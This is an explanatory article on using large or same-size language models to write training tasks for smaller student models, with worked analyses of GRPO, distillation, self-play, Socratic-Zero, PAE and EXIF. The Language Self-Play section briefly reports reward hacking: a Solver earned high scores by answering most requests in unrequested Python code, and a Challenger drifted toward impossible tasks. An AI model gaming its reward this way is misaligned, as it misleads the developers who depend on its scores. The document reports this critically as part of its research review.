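# Using a larger model to explore and set training tasks for a smaller one

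## How one model sets the training tasks of another

Language models acquire many of their skills by practising on tasks with feedback, such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and errands on a simulated website. People used to write or collect nearly all of these tasks. In a growing number of training projects, a language model now writes the questions, or acts in a software environment and turns what it finds into exercises, and the developers train another model on these tasks. The model that produces the tasks is the *explorer*, also called the proposer, challenger, generator or teacher. The model whose weights change is the *student*, also called the solver, executor or player.

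Developers of such a system have to decide how large the explorer should be. A large model may be able to recognize a good exercise. A copy of the student is already available and has the same ability as the student. Running a small model many thousands of times takes little compute.

### The loop and its four roles

Suppose the student is a small model learning school mathematics. The explorer receives a prompt that asks for a problem about ratios, and writes one. The student attempts the problem several times, and the attempts differ because language models pick their words partly at random. A judge marks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with a reference answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The loop also returns the student's results to the explorer, often as a single number called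 the *pass rate*, which is the share of attempts that the judge accepted. Some loops use that number to train the explorer, while others paste the student's mistakes into the explorer's next prompt. The sequence of tasks that the student meets across rounds is its curriculum.

Besides the explorer and the student, this loop has a *judge*, the program or model that decides whether an attempt counts as correct, and an *answer source*, which supplies reference answers, demonstrations or probabilities for the student to copy. One model can fill several of these four roles, and some loops have no answer source.

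*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks judges by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they cannot accept a false proof. Next come tests that run a program, then trained reward models and language models that grade, and last a model's confidence in its own answer. Systems that train on their own data have improved most where the judge ranks high, though the survey presents this only as a qualitative pattern.

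The everyday word "teacher" blurs these jobs together. Take a student with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and the usual measure of its size) and a helper with 70 billion. The helper could do any of three things:

| Job of the 70B model | What it does | Where the rest comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Writes the questions | A program checks the answers |
| Answer source | Writes worked solutions, or supplies token probabilities | Questions come from an existing dataset |
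| Judge | Grades the student's attempts | Questions come from an existing dataset |

All three projects could truthfully report that a 70B teacher trained a 3B student, but a gain in one would be very weak evidence about the other two. This is the main reason studies of "larger teachers" are hard to compare.

### Learning from checked attempts

Most of the recent loops train the student by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a network that estimates how good a response is. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct, and nothing otherwise.

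A bare reward of 1 or 0 does not show whether an attempt was good for this student on this task. The usual remedy had been to train a second network, about as large as the student, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If r is the reward of one attempt, its "advantage" is

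A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the success has an advantage of about +2.5 and each failure about −0.35. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of about +0.94 and each failure about −0.94. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task does not change the student.

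If the student solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, all eight attempts succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. At a pass rate of 2%, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, and all eight almost never succeed.

| Pass rate | Chance that eight attempts include a success and a failure |
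|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |

The figures are symmetrical, so a task that the student solves 98% of the time is as wasteful as one it solves 2% of the time. For tasks it solves between 20% and 80% of the time, the chance that a group yields a signal is at least 83.2%, as *DRIFT* (2026) also calculates. At 2%, the student needs nearly seven groups on average, or more than fifty attempts, to get a signal. Larger groups raise the chance, though not for a task that the student never solves. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, which raises the chance at 2% to about 73% but takes eight times the computing.

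Ordinary datasets contain many tasks that a model always solves or always fails. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a model of 1.7 billion parameters attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training it. On 51.4% of them, it got either all eight attempts right or all eight wrong. Koyluoglu then trained the model either on problems drawn at random or on problems from whichever difficulty band was currently producing the most mixed results. Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 37.5% to 41.6% with random problems and to 42.9% with chosen ones. The 1.3-point advantage, averaged over two runs per setting, is modest, but it required no additional attempts.

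Koyluoglu's method can only choose among existing problems. Much of an explorer's appeal is that it can write new ones at the level where the student sometimes succeeds. But a student's mixed results are only weak evidence that a problem is good, because an ambiguous question can also produce them.

### Learning from a stronger model's output

Distillation trains a student model on another model's outputs or token probabilities (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the simplest version, the stronger model, called the teacher, writes out answers and the student learns to reproduce them, which requires only text. In a richer version, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the answer alone because they show which other continuations were nearly as good. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy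 Distillation* describes a weakness of both versions, which is that the student practises in situations the teacher gets into, and these often differ from the ones the student gets into itself. A small model may make a mistake in the second line of a calculation that the large one never would, and nothing in its training shows how to continue from there.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response instead of the teacher, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Training then shrinks the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The standard measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the tokens of the response (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The variant that needs the least computation scores only the token the student wrote, raising its probability where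 the teacher rates it higher than the student does and lowering it where the teacher rates it lower. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues tested the approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, the students gained 2.1 times as much as they did from ordinary distillation on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. For the later Qwen3 models, Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites better results than reinforcement learning in roughly a tenth of the computing hours.

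Much of this efficiency comes from denser feedback. A reward is one number for a whole attempt, whereas the teacher gives probabilities for every token, so the student can still learn from a task on which all eight attempts fail. However, the quality of the feedback depends on how well the teacher handles the student's situation. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, warn that a capable teacher can mislead the student once an attempt has gone wrong. They also report that a small student sometimes does worse with a much stronger teacher than with a moderately strong one, an effect known as the capacity gap. None of these results concerns explorers. Agarwal and colleagues took their questions from existing datasets and used the large model only as a source of answers.

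### One model in both seats

In a self-play loop, copies of one model set the tasks and solve them. Self-play is therefore the natural baseline for any larger explorer, which has to beat what the student can achieve with itself. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a particularly simple example at Meta from a single Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A special prompt makes the model act as "Challenger" and write an instruction meant to stress-test another model. Without that prompt, the same weights act as "Solver" and respond to the instruction.

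In each round, the Challenger writes a batch of instructions, the Solver answers each one several times, and a separate reward model, also with 3 billion parameters, scores the answers. There is no source of correct answers. The Solver's advantage for each answer is its score minus the average score for that instruction, much as in GRPO. That average also measures how hard the instruction was. The Challenger's advantage is the average for the whole batch minus the average for the instruction, so training favours instructions on which the Solver did badly. Both updates change the same weights.

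The instructions got harder over training. After 500 rounds the Challenger produced a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 it produced an impossible task, which was to build a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. Rewarding a Challenger for low scores encourages such tasks, and other loops, such as R-Zero, reward tasks of middling difficulty instead. In some runs the exchanges became nonsense. With an earlier reward model, the Solver also scored well by answering most requests in Python code, even when no one had asked for a program. Kuba and colleagues countered this by having the original, untrained model rate each exchange for clarity and usefulness on a seven-point scale, and adding that rating to the rewards of both sides.

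On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The self-play model won 40.6% of comparisons, and a model trained with GRPO on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. The untrained model would win about a third against itself, since ties count separately. Applying self-play after the GRPO training raised that model's rate to 43.1%. The improvement was uneven. The rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on one group of conversational prompts but fell on another, made up of typical chatbot queries.

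A small model can gain about as much from instructions it writes itself as from a ready-made collection, at least on AlpacaEval. The term "data-free" overstates the method's independence from data, though, because the reward model had learned its judgements from preference data. When Kuba and colleagues used a weaker reward model, rewards rose but AlpacaEval results did not improve.

### Origins

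The idea predates its use with language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two agents, Alice and Bob, with the same network design but separate weights. Alice moves through a small simulated world, perhaps opening a door and switching off a light, and then stops. Bob has to undo what she did or, if the world resets, repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step he takes, and Alice gains reward for every step he takes beyond the number she took. This favors tasks that are quick for her and slow for him, so her best strategy is to set the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. Because Alice sets each task by performing it, every task is possible in a world that resets.

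*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) lets the explorer build the student's environment, for example by placing the walls of a maze. An explorer rewarded for the student's failures soon walls off the goal. The paper's method, PAIRED, adds a second solver and rewards the explorer with the second solver's score minus the student's. Both solvers get the same score on an unsolvable maze, so the explorer gets no reward for building one. The Challenger in Language Self-Play has no second solver, and its submarine is the language-model equivalent of the walled-off goal.

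In *LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024), a stronger model writes training problems for a weaker one, whereas Alice and Bob were equals. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the student, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, on a few examples and tested it on those same examples. They gave GPT-3.5 each problem the student got wrong, together with the correct answer, and GPT-3.5 wrote a similar problem with a worked solution. They added the new problems to the training set and retrained the student from its original weights. After ten rounds, GPT-3.5 had added 391 problems to the 74 seed problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the student's accuracy had risen from 0.99% to 19.56%. With all 7,473 training problems as seeds, the gain was much smaller, from 36.0% to 41.2%. Both results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Lee and colleagues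 picked the best version of the student by its score on the test problems.

The feedback step seems to matter. Starting from 100 seed problems, the student reached 23.7% accuracy after ten rounds that each added one new problem per mistake. It reached only 16.3% after a single round that added slightly more problems in total, and 19.9% with 471 randomly chosen real problems added instead. On a question-classification task, however, accuracy was ten points higher with extra real examples than with synthetic ones.

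Lee and colleagues also tried different stronger models with the same 74 seeds. Llama-2-70B brought the student to 11.8%, another 70B model called Airoboros to 15.0%, GPT-3.5 to 19.6% and GPT-4-Turbo to 19.8%. The two 70B models differed by about three points, while GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the four at mathematics, beat GPT-3.5 by only 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues argue that the stronger model need not be bigger than the student, or even good at the target task, as long as it can write a sound variation on a problem when given the answer. Their comparison doesn't show why some models helped more than others, because each model wrote both the new questions and the solutions from which the student learned.

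## The case for an explorer larger than the student

LLM2LLM leaves open whether using a stronger model to write the problems helps by itself. The argument for a larger explorer is that it does, because large models are generally better than small ones at four parts of the job.

Larger models have learned more facts and methods from their training data, so they can invent exercises that cover more topics and techniques. They make fewer mistakes, so fewer of their exercises contradict themselves, omit a necessary number or have no solution. They also get further in a software environment. For example, a small agent that cannot get past the front page of an online shop will never discover that the shop handles returns, while a larger agent can reach the returns page and write an exercise about it. Larger models are also better at finding the mistake in a failed attempt, which should let them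 aim the next exercise at the student's weakness.

Each premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow directly. An explorer's advantage matters only if the student's scores rise after training. A small student may never solve a large model's best problems, and under GRPO, problems it never solves have no effect on training. A filter that takes little compute may also remove invalid exercises so well that it hardly matters how many of them the explorer writes.

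### Socratic-Zero

*Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematics training loop around a very large explorer. The explorer, called the "teacher", is Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, whose weights stay fixed. The student is Qwen3-8B-Base, with 8 billion parameters. A third model, the "generator", has 32 billion parameters and learns to imitate how the teacher writes questions.

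The loop starts from 100 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. Wang and colleagues chose questions that the untrained student solved in 10% to 70% of its attempts. In each round the student attempts every question eight times and the teacher marks the attempts. What happens next depends on the pass rate:

- If the student solved a question only some of the time, the teacher receives one of the failed attempts and writes a new question aimed at that error, along with a worked solution.
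- If the student solved it every time, the teacher writes a harder variant.
- If the student never solved it, the teacher writes no variants for the time being. It also solves the question again itself, and the loop discards the question if the teacher cannot reproduce its own answer.

One seed question was to find all x satisfying (2x − 5)/(x + 3) ≥ 2. By the third round it had become (2x − 5)/(x² − 9) + 1/(x + 3) ≤ (4x + 1)/(x − 3)², which requires the same kind of reasoning but has more places where a solver can make a mistake.

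The student learns by direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two answers to the same question more likely relative to the worse one. Normally both answers come from the student, but when all eight of its attempts fail, the teacher's solution serves as the better answer.

The generator trains on examples that each contain an old question, a failed attempt and the new question that the teacher wrote in response. Each example carries a weight, or "utility", that depends on the student's pass rate s on the new question:

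U = exp(−(s − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²)).

The weight is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.46 at 25% or 75%, and about 0.04 at 0% or 100%. The generator therefore mostly imitates questions that the student gets right about half the time. This weighting made little difference. Models trained on the generator's questions averaged 35.72% on the benchmarks with it and 35.52% with equal weights for all questions.

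The student's own results were much more striking. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9 |
| Initial fine-tuning | 35.9 |
| Initial fine-tuning, then static augmentation | 40.7 |
| Initial fine-tuning, then three rounds of LLM2LLM | 40.9 |
| Initial fine-tuning, then Socratic-Zero, round 1 | 38.7 |
| Socratic-Zero, round 2 | 41.7 |
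| Socratic-Zero, round 3 | 56.1 |

Socratic-Zero beat static augmentation by 15.4 points. Static augmentation trains the student on a fixed set of synthetic questions written without regard to its mistakes. The paper's headline gain of 20.2 points is measured against the fine-tuned student. Most of that gain came in the third round, which added 14.4 points after the first two rounds added about three each. Two other students, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-14B, gained 9.5 and 8.5 points over their fine-tuned versions, so the 8B student's result may be unusually favourable.

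Besides the 100 seed questions, the method also used 1,500 difficult problems for the initial fine-tuning, and the loop depended on that fine-tuning. After three rounds, the fine-tuned student scored 28.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Without the fine-tuning, the same three rounds raised the base model's score only from 9.6% to 12.0%.

We cannot tell from this experiment how much of the gain is due to a large explorer, because the teacher that explores also supplies the answers and acts as the judge. Whenever the student fails eight times, it trains on the teacher's solutions, which is a form of distillation. The comparison with static augmentation changes the training algorithm as well as the questions, and Wang and colleagues report no run of the loop with a smaller teacher.

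The source of responses can matter a great deal by itself. In *DISA* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, a large model supplies sample responses but no questions. Replacing the usual 235B model with a 4B one lowered a 4B student's average score from 65.5 to 37.1, while the untrained student scored 29.7. That drop is larger than Socratic-Zero's whole improvement. The methods differ too much to compare directly, but strong answers could plausibly account for much of that improvement.

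### Comparing writers of questions

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the explorer's effect. They gave eight models the same 1,000 seed problems and collected 3,000 new questions from each. Qwen3-235B then tried to solve every question, and the ones it solved became training data for a different student, an 8B model based on Llama. So the answers appear to come from the same model in every case, and only the model writing the questions varies.

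| Writer of the questions | Share that Qwen3-235B solved | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | n/a | 32.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.1% | 34.97 |
| GPT-5 | 95.8% | 36.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 96.5% | 36.62 |
| Grok 4 | 95.7% | 37.01 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.1% | 37.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 37.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.9% | 37.63 |
| Socratic-Zero's 32B generator | 95.6% | 37.72 |

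Wang and colleagues emphasize the generator's narrow lead over much larger models. It beat its 235B teacher by 0.59 points and GPT-5 by 1.10. These differences are too small to support a ranking. Two of the seven benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and the paper gives no margins of error. The reported averages are also between 1.4 and 2.2 points higher than the plain means of the seven benchmark scores printed beside them. The plain means are 36.0 for the generator, 35.2 for its teacher, 35.1 for GPT-5 and 33.5 for the ordinary Qwen3-32B. The order is the same, but a gap of half a point means little when the averages are uncertain by more than that.

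Of the eight models that wrote questions, only the ordinary Qwen3-32B gave clearly different results. Students trained on its questions scored about two points lower than those trained on questions from Qwen3-235B, which is some support for a larger explorer. But DeepSeek-V3.1 has nearly three times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B, and its questions helped slightly less. Similarly, in LLM2LLM, GPT-4-Turbo was hardly more useful than GPT-3.5. All eight models were at least four times the size of the student, so the comparison doesn't cover explorers of the student's own size.

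The middle column supports the premise that larger models write more valid tasks, since about 11% of Qwen3-32B's questions failed the check, compared with 3% to 6% of the larger models' questions. But the check is rough. A defective question passes if Qwen3-235B answers it anyway, and a sound one fails if its solution needs more than the 4,096 tokens allowed. Training on the teacher's examples also brought a 32B model up to the level of the larger ones, so using a larger model is not the only way to get valid questions.

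In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a stronger question writer can replace one fitted to the student. They used on-policy distillation, so the teacher's token probabilities replaced reference answers. Student and teacher were both 4B models, but the teacher had received further training and was much better at programming. Each model wrote questions before and after reinforcement learning. The reward favoured questions on which the two models' predictions differed, provided that the teacher's top words were already among the student's likely ones.

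Before this training, the teacher's questions were more useful than the student's on two of three programming benchmarks. The training improved both models' questions, and afterwards neither model's were consistently better. The trained copy of the student produced better results than the untrained teacher across the three benchmarks. Because the two models are the same size, the experiment tests the effect of an explorer's skill, not its size. It still weakens the case for prompting the strongest available model without training it.

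A fixed explorer's questions may also stop suiting a student that keeps improving. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports that freezing the question writer's weights lowered the student's results across models and benchmarks, and attributes the drop to questions that stop becoming harder and more varied. Socratic-Zero's teacher is frozen too, but it sees new mistakes in every round, which may be enough to keep its questions relevant.

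### Larger models as sources of solutions

Two further studies bear on the size or strength of a "teacher", and both mainly concern solutions. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChartVerse*, train models to answer questions about charts. Their pipeline divides the work among several models:

1. A 7B coding model writes programs that draw complicated charts.
2. A text-only 30B model reads each program and writes a script that computes some result from the chart's data. It then writes a question to which that result is the answer.
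3. A 30B vision model looks at the chart and attempts the question three times. The pipeline keeps questions with both right and wrong attempts, and the correct reasoning becomes the text that the student learns to reproduce.

An 8B student trained on 600,000 of these samples improved from 56.9 to 62.5, averaged over a set of chart benchmarks. Liu and colleagues then used a 235B vision model as the teacher to produce only 100,000 samples, and the same student reached 64.1.

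The comparison kept the same student and benchmarks but changed both the teacher and the number of samples. It did not include a run of the 8B student on 100,000 samples from the smaller, 30B teacher. Such a run would probably have scored below 62.5, since a 4B student scored 57.8 with 100,000 samples from that teacher and 59.7 with 600,000. The larger teacher's advantage may therefore be bigger than the 1.6 points reported.

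It is much less clear that this is an advantage in exploring. In the main pipeline, the vision model writes the reasoning and filters the questions, while other models draw the charts and write the questions. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the larger model took over any of that work. It does have some influence over the tasks through the filter, which drops questions the model always gets right. A 235B model may always get right a question that a 30B model gets right one time in three. But the result mostly suggests that higher-quality worked solutions can make up for having fewer of them. Even that is not a general rule. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, a 4B student averaged 35.7 on programming benchmarks with a 30B teacher and 39.6 with a 4B one, an instance of the capacity gap.

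*Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026) compared four frontier models as teachers of programming: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. All four attempted the same public problems, and a program ran their solutions against hidden tests. On 150 difficult competition problems, Gemini solved 77%, Claude and Codex 69% each, and Grok 50%, though some of Grok's failures were empty replies that may have been technical faults.

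Kim then trained students on verified solutions from Claude, Codex and Grok, leaving Gemini out of this part, and the students got worse. A 7B coding model solved 76.7% of 150 simple test problems before training, 74.0% after learning from Claude's solutions, 70.0% after Codex's and 69.3% after Grok's. A 32B student also got worse with every teacher. When the 7B student learned from all three teachers' solutions together, it solved 72.7% of the simple problems, and the number it solved out of 68 competition problems fell from four to two.

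Reinforcement learning on the same material, scored by the tests, raised the number of competition problems solved from four to six at best and five at the end. Kim regards the contrast between the two methods as robust and concludes that the teachers are valuable for building an environment where the student can practise. The evidence is too weak to support this. With 68 problems, the standard error of the student's initial score is about three percentage points, as large as the best improvement, so this is close to a null result. The teachers also didn't write the practice problems, which came from public collections. The experiment does cast doubt on the idea that solutions from a frontier model are bound to help a student that is already competent.

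### Proposing tasks and performing them

The argument for a larger explorer assumes that a model good at performing tasks is also good at proposing them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, argue that these are separate abilities. It is easy to think of a task for a shopping site, such as putting a particular product in the basket, and easy to tell from the final screen whether the product is there. Finding the product by clicking through the site is harder. If the same is true of models, one that performs tasks badly could still propose and evaluate useful ones.

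In this system, a proposer receives the name of a website, or a few screenshots of it, and suggests tasks. The student sees only screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. An evaluator looks at the last three screenshots and the student's final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The student then learns to imitate its own successful attempts. One model, with fixed weights, acts as both proposer and evaluator.

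The student was LLaVa-7B, a vision-language model that initially completed none of the test tasks. Since it had no successes to learn from, Zhou and colleagues first trained it on recordings of Claude 3 Sonnet carrying out tasks on 85 other websites. It then completed 18.0% of the tasks in a simplified version of WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. They then ran the loop with three different proposers, one of which was no larger than the student.

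| Proposer and evaluator | Its own success rate as an agent | Student's success rate after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 7.5% | 23.1% |

The 7B proposer was a much weaker agent than the student, yet the student gained 5.1 points with it, compared with 6.6 with Claude 3 Sonnet and 8.0 with the 72B model. The pattern was similar on 13 live websites, where Qwen2VL-7B completed only 1.4% of the tasks itself. The student went from 14.9% to 21.7% with Qwen2VL-7B and to 22.3% with Claude. The difference was somewhat larger on websites the student had never practised on, where it scored 13.7% with Qwen2VL-7B and 16.3% with Claude.

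This supports the claim that how well a model performs tasks is a poor guide to how useful it is at proposing them. It also weakens the case for a much larger explorer, since a 7B one provided most of the benefit. But each change of proposer was also a change of evaluator, so a model that proposed worse tasks but marked them more accurately would look just as good. The best and worst proposers were also only about six tasks apart on the 208 tasks of the simplified WebArena. The models date from 2024, when the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed only about half of the tasks, and the asymmetry may have narrowed as agents have improved.

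The initial training with Claude is better evidence for using a larger model. The student did not succeed at anything until it was trained on demonstrations from Claude, a stronger agent, working on other websites. This supports the premise that large models can reach places the student cannot. But Claude helped by providing demonstrations, and easier tasks might also have got the student started. Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

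### Diagnosing mistakes

A larger explorer is supposed to target its questions better because it understands the student's errors better. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. One model, the actor, attempts a problem, and a second model, the coach, reads the attempt and writes short notes on what went wrong, what is worth keeping and what to try next. The actor then tries again with the notes in its prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the coach, rewarding it if the second attempt is correct. The actor's weights do not change.

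A 4B coach raised a 4B actor's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 67.7% to 74.4% before the coach was trained and to 78.6% afterwards, so good diagnosis clearly helps. But when Chen and colleagues paired the same actor with coaches of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters, accuracy was similar across the three trained coaches and also across the three untrained ones, both with one guided attempt and with nine in succession. The actor's size mattered far more, which suggests to them that the limiting factor is how well the actor can use advice.

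The experiment does not refute the premise. The largest coach was only twice the size of the actor, a much smaller gap than between Socratic-Zero's teacher and student. The coach also wrote notes for an immediate second attempt, which is a different task from writing exercises that change a model's weights. Within the range tested, though, larger models showed no particular advantage in finding a smaller model's mistakes.

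### The cost of a large explorer

Running a large model many thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Socratic-Zero used 8 graphics processors for training and another 16, with 3,072 gigabytes of memory between them, to run the teacher. Liu and colleagues, who got most of their data from the 30B models, used 128 processors for about four days to write scripts and questions, and for another five to produce the reasoning. Measuring the complexity of the charts took 64 processors three more days. Making the data took about 1,340 processor-days in total, compared with about 176 for training the 8B student.

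Running a large explorer is easier to justify when several students can train on its tasks. ChartVerse, for example, used its data to train students of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Sharing tasks saves less when the explorer responds to one student's mistakes, because the next student will make different ones. The more closely the explorer fits its tasks to one student, the more often it has to be run again.

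Another reply is to distil the explorer itself. Socratic-Zero's 32B generator learned from its teacher's questions and then wrote questions that were at least as useful. It has about a seventh of the parameters of its teacher, Qwen3-235B, although the paper describes it as over 20 times smaller. At 16 bits per parameter, the generator's weights take up about 64 gigabytes and the teacher's about 470, so the generator needs less hardware. Whether it also needs less computation is doubtful, because the teacher activates only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while the generator uses all 32 billion.

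The process also still needed the large model. It wrote the examples used to train the generator, and in the comparison of question writers it attempted every question the generator produced. A system with a small explorer may still use a lot of compute if a large model has to supply the answers. A small explorer would save more compute in domains such as programming, where running tests can replace a model's answers.

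Researchers at AI developers have published several of these experiments. Socratic-Zero has nine authors, seven of them affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Half of Proposer-Agent-Evaluator's authors were at Amazon, and the coaching study comes from Microsoft Research. These papers show that developers are interested in having one model set or guide another's work, but they describe research systems with small open models, not how the companies train their commercial products.

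The developer of the most capable model may have no larger model to use as an explorer. *SwS* (2025) addresses a similar problem with the model that supplies reference answers. It finds the topics on which a student is weak, generates new problems on them and normally has a strong model answer them. In one test, the answers came instead from a 7B mathematics model that was generally weaker than the 7B student. The student still improved after a filter removed problems on which the two models consistently disagreed. A model that is weaker overall can evidently still help on problems it answers reliably.

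## The case for a copy of the student as explorer

The argument for using a copy of the student as explorer is that setting useful tasks and solving hard ones are different abilities, so a model may be able to set useful tasks before it can solve hard ones. If a weaker model can supply some useful answers, a model with the student's ability may be able to supply useful questions.

Some problems are much easier to write than to solve. Anyone who can multiply out (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can ask for the roots of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 and already know the answer, but a solver has to find the factors. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) add in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* that a language model sees a vast number of easy problems in its original training, so it may fail at a difficult calculus problem and still be able to write chain rule exercises that would prepare it for that problem.

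Every developer can use a copy of the student. The copy's results are a good first guide to what the student will find hard, although the two models become less alike as the student trains.

All this assumes that the student's weights contain knowledge the student does not yet use when solving problems. A copy cannot write an exercise on a subject it knows nothing about, unless it has a way to learn about it.

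### Acting first and naming the task afterwards

One way to find out is to act in an environment. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, built a method called EXIF in which the explorer acts first and decides afterwards what the task was. They call the explorer Alice and the student Bob, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues did in 2017. Each round has four steps:

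1. The explorer acts in the environment without a set goal. A loose instruction keeps it from behaving at random, such as to shop as a particular fictional person would or to stay alive in a game.
2. It reads the record of its own actions and writes an instruction that those actions would have fulfilled. If it searched for trousers, selected grey and a size and bought them, the instruction becomes a request for grey trousers in that size.
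3. The student learns by imitation to produce those actions when it receives that instruction.
4. The student attempts tasks. The explorer reads some of the attempts and writes brief advice for its own next exploration, so that the next batch of examples covers what the student does badly.

If the task is set after the explorer acts, the explorer can correctly demonstrate a task it would have failed if given it in advance. For example, if it buys an item, the task becomes to buy that item.

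Yang and colleagues tested the method in two text-based environments. Webshop simulates an online shop, where the agent receives a request and earns up to 100 points for how closely its purchase matches the request. Only a perfect match counts as a success. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements that range from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe. The explorer was GPT-4o, and the students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. GPT-4o explored Webshop in four rounds of 250 shopping trips and Crafter in three rounds of 50 games.

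For comparison, GPT-4o also worked in the usual order, proposing tasks and then trying to carry them out. Yang and colleagues counted an example as valid if the task was possible and the recorded actions matched the instruction. With exploration first, 85% of the examples were valid in Webshop and 70% in Crafter, compared with fewer than 30% with proposals first. In Crafter, GPT-4o proposed smelting raw beef in a furnace and placing a torch in a dark cave, but the game has no raw beef or torches. The rates also depend on how well GPT-4o carried out the tasks, since a sensible proposal produced an invalid example if it failed.

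The next table gives the results for the Qwen student. "Skills" are the Crafter achievements that the agent completed in at least half of ten trials when it was told what to do and had the necessary items. "Progress" is the average share of the 22 achievements it reached in one game, starting with nothing.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Webshop reward | Webshop success | Crafter skills | Crafter progress |
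|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 5.0% | 9 | 11.6% |
| Tasks proposed first | 38.6 | 6.6% | 10 | 24.5% |
| Exploration first, no feedback | 42.1 | 6.6% | 11 | 26.2% |
| Exploration first, with feedback (EXIF) | 52.6 | 12.4% | 15 | 30.4% |
| *GPT-4o itself, for comparison* | 16.5 | 11.4% | 15 | 35.5% |

Exploring first helped the student surprisingly little, given how much the validity rates differed. It raised the Webshop reward by 3.5 points over proposing first and left the success rate unchanged. Perhaps the student still learns how to operate the site from wrongly labelled demonstrations. Feedback added 10.5 points with the same number of examples. Without feedback, more data stopped helping after one or two rounds.

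The advice was simple. After an early round in Webshop, GPT-4o's advice to itself was to use more detailed keywords, because broad searches were lowering the reward. Later advice was to click on sizes and other options. The student's behaviour changed accordingly. When one request specified grey, relaxed-fit trousers in a certain size, the student at first searched for "men's pants", clicked on an item and bought it. A round later, it included the fit and size in its search and selected the right colour and size before buying. In Crafter, the advice moved from stone tools to the materials for iron ones.

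Yang and colleagues describe the process as free of human intervention, which is only partly true. In Webshop, they used the rewards on 50 of the benchmark's validation tasks to choose which attempts to show the explorer, so the process used some outside information about what counts as a good purchase.

### Replacing GPT-4o with the student's own model

Yang and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-7B, the same model as the student, as the explorer. They published the results as a bar chart without exact scores. In Webshop, the student did almost as well as it had with GPT-4o as the explorer, so its reward was close to 52.6. In Crafter, it improved well beyond the untrained model's 9 skills and 11.6% progress, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether it came close to the 15 skills and 30.4% progress it reached with GPT-4o.

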